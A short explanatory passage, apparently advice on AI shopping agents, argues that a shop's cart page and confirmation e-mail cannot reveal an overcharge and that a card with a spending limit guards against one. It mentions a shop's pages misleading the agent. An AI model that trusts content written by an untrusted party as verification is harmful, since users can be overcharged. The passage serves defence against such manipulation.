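Every check before payment compares trusted information with what the shop displays. If the cart page shows £60 and the shop charges £72, the difference appears only in the bank's record. A confirmation e-mail doesn't help, because the shop writes that too. Using a payment card with a £60 limit would be better than finding the overcharge afterwards, because the bank would refuse the payment even if the shop's pages had misled the agent.
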